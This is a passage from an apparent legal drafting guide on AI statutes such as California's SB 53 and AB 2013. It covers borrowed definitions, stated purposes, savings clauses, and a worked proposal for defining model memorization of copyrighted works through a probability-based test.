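A definition from a standards body lets companies follow one rule in several countries, and experts have usually debated its wording already. It also keeps its technical meaning in the statute, as "working conditions" did in *Corning*. But legislators may apply the definition to something it wasn't written for, as California did when it used the OECD's definition of a "system" to define a "model".

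A drafter who borrows a definition should check every place where the statute uses the term and specify which edition of the standard applies. If the statute adopts the definition "as amended", a private or foreign body can change the law without a legislative vote. If it adopts the definition as of a fixed date, the statute's definition may come to differ from the standard's. A fixed date is safer for a law with penalties, because people can find out what the law requires.

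### Stating a purpose and listing examples

SB 53's findings state that the law should track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A judge could use this to decide whether the computation used to generate attempts in reinforcement learning counts toward the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. The judge could not use it to cover a model trained with 9×10^25 operations, however advanced, because that total is below the threshold.

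Opponents can also attack a law's stated purpose. xAI argued that California wanted to influence what models say, citing a legislative analysis of AB 2013 that mentioned identifying and reducing bias. Bernal answered that nothing in the law's text suggests this. As Lawfare notes, a law that compels a company to publish information regulates its speech, so the law's wording can affect how strictly a court reviews it. In a disclosure law, a plain purpose such as helping customers compare products is easier to defend than a contested social aim.

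Examples were probably the main reason AB 2013 withstood the vagueness challenge, since its twelve topics show what kind of summary the legislature wanted. But courts also use examples to narrow general words. If every example of a "model" in a statute generates text, a company will argue that the word excludes a model that controls a robot. A drafter can reduce this risk by choosing examples that differ in ways that shouldn't affect coverage, and by naming one or two things the definition excludes. Wording like "includes but is not limited to", as in the EU's definition of text and data mining, also helps.

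### Leaving older statutes alone

A new AI law can change how courts read an old one, as the later extension of a tax exemption did in *News Corp*. A legislature that wants to avoid this can write:

> Nothing in this Act implies that an earlier statute did or did not apply to an AI system.

Such a clause leaves a known doubt in place, so legislators who agree about the older statute should amend it instead. Often they don't agree, and then the clause is better than silence, because both sides will claim that silence supports them.

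A statute's definitions can also influence how courts read other laws. AB 2013 treats testing as training, and a lawyer in a copyright case might cite that as evidence of ordinary usage. An easy precaution is to limit definitions to "purposes of this chapter", as SB 53 does. Words like "now known or later developed" open a statute to new methods but don't stop its definitions from being used elsewhere.

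### Rewriting a clause on memorization

Suppose a bill contains this clause:

> A developer shall take reasonable measures to ensure that its AI does not memorize copyrighted works.

"Its AI" could mean the model file or the chatbot, and a filter would be a reasonable measure for one and irrelevant to the other. "Memorize" has several competing definitions among engineers. Nor does the clause indicate how much of a work matters, or how easily it has to come out. A measurable version could read:

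A statute could prohibit developers from releasing, without the owner's permission, a model that memorizes a copyrighted work. It could define memorization by a test of the model file, run without filters and with the model's token probabilities unaltered. The test would use 500 passages of 40 consecutive words, drawn at random from the work. A model would retain a passage if, given the 40 words before it, the model had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of continuing with exactly that passage. A passage would not count if a model of similar size, trained without the work, also met that threshold. A model that retained at least 10 of the 500 passages would be treated as having memorized the work.

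The clause uses words because different models cut the same text into different tokens. Forty words are about 53 tokens, so a chance of 1 in 1,000 requires an average probability of about 0.88 per token:

0.88^53 = 0.001

The drafter has now made a choice that a court interpreting "copy" would have to make without guidance from the statute. The earlier passage with a half-percent chance would count if it were long enough, but one with a chance of 1 in 10^27 would not.

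Whoever runs the test needs the model's probabilities. With them, one calculation per passage is enough. A tester who can only send prompts would need about 3,000 attempts to be 95 percent sure of seeing a passage that appears once in 1,000:

1 − 0.999^3000 = 0.95

For 500 passages, that is 1.5 million prompts. The statute should therefore also give a regulator or an independent tester access to the probabilities.

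This definition still has several problems. If a model retains exactly 2 percent of a novel's passages, it will reach 10 passages in some random draws and fall short in others, so the statute should fix the number of draws. A model that changes one word in every passage retains nothing under paragraph 2, although a reader would recognize the book. Song lyrics are too short to supply 500 passages, and the match for "Männer" in GEMA's case was only 15 words long, so songs would need their own test. Pictures and tunes have no words to count. Paragraph 3 works for an obscure novel, but every large model may have been trained on *Harry Potter*.

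No developer can test every copyrighted work before release, so the legislature also has to decide whether the duty should begin only when an owner complains. The figures of 40 words, 1 in 1,000 and 10 in 500 are policy choices that experiments can't settle. The clause also doesn't determine whether a model that fails the test is a "copy" under copyright law. If the legislature doesn't want courts to use the test to decide that question, it should say so in the statute.
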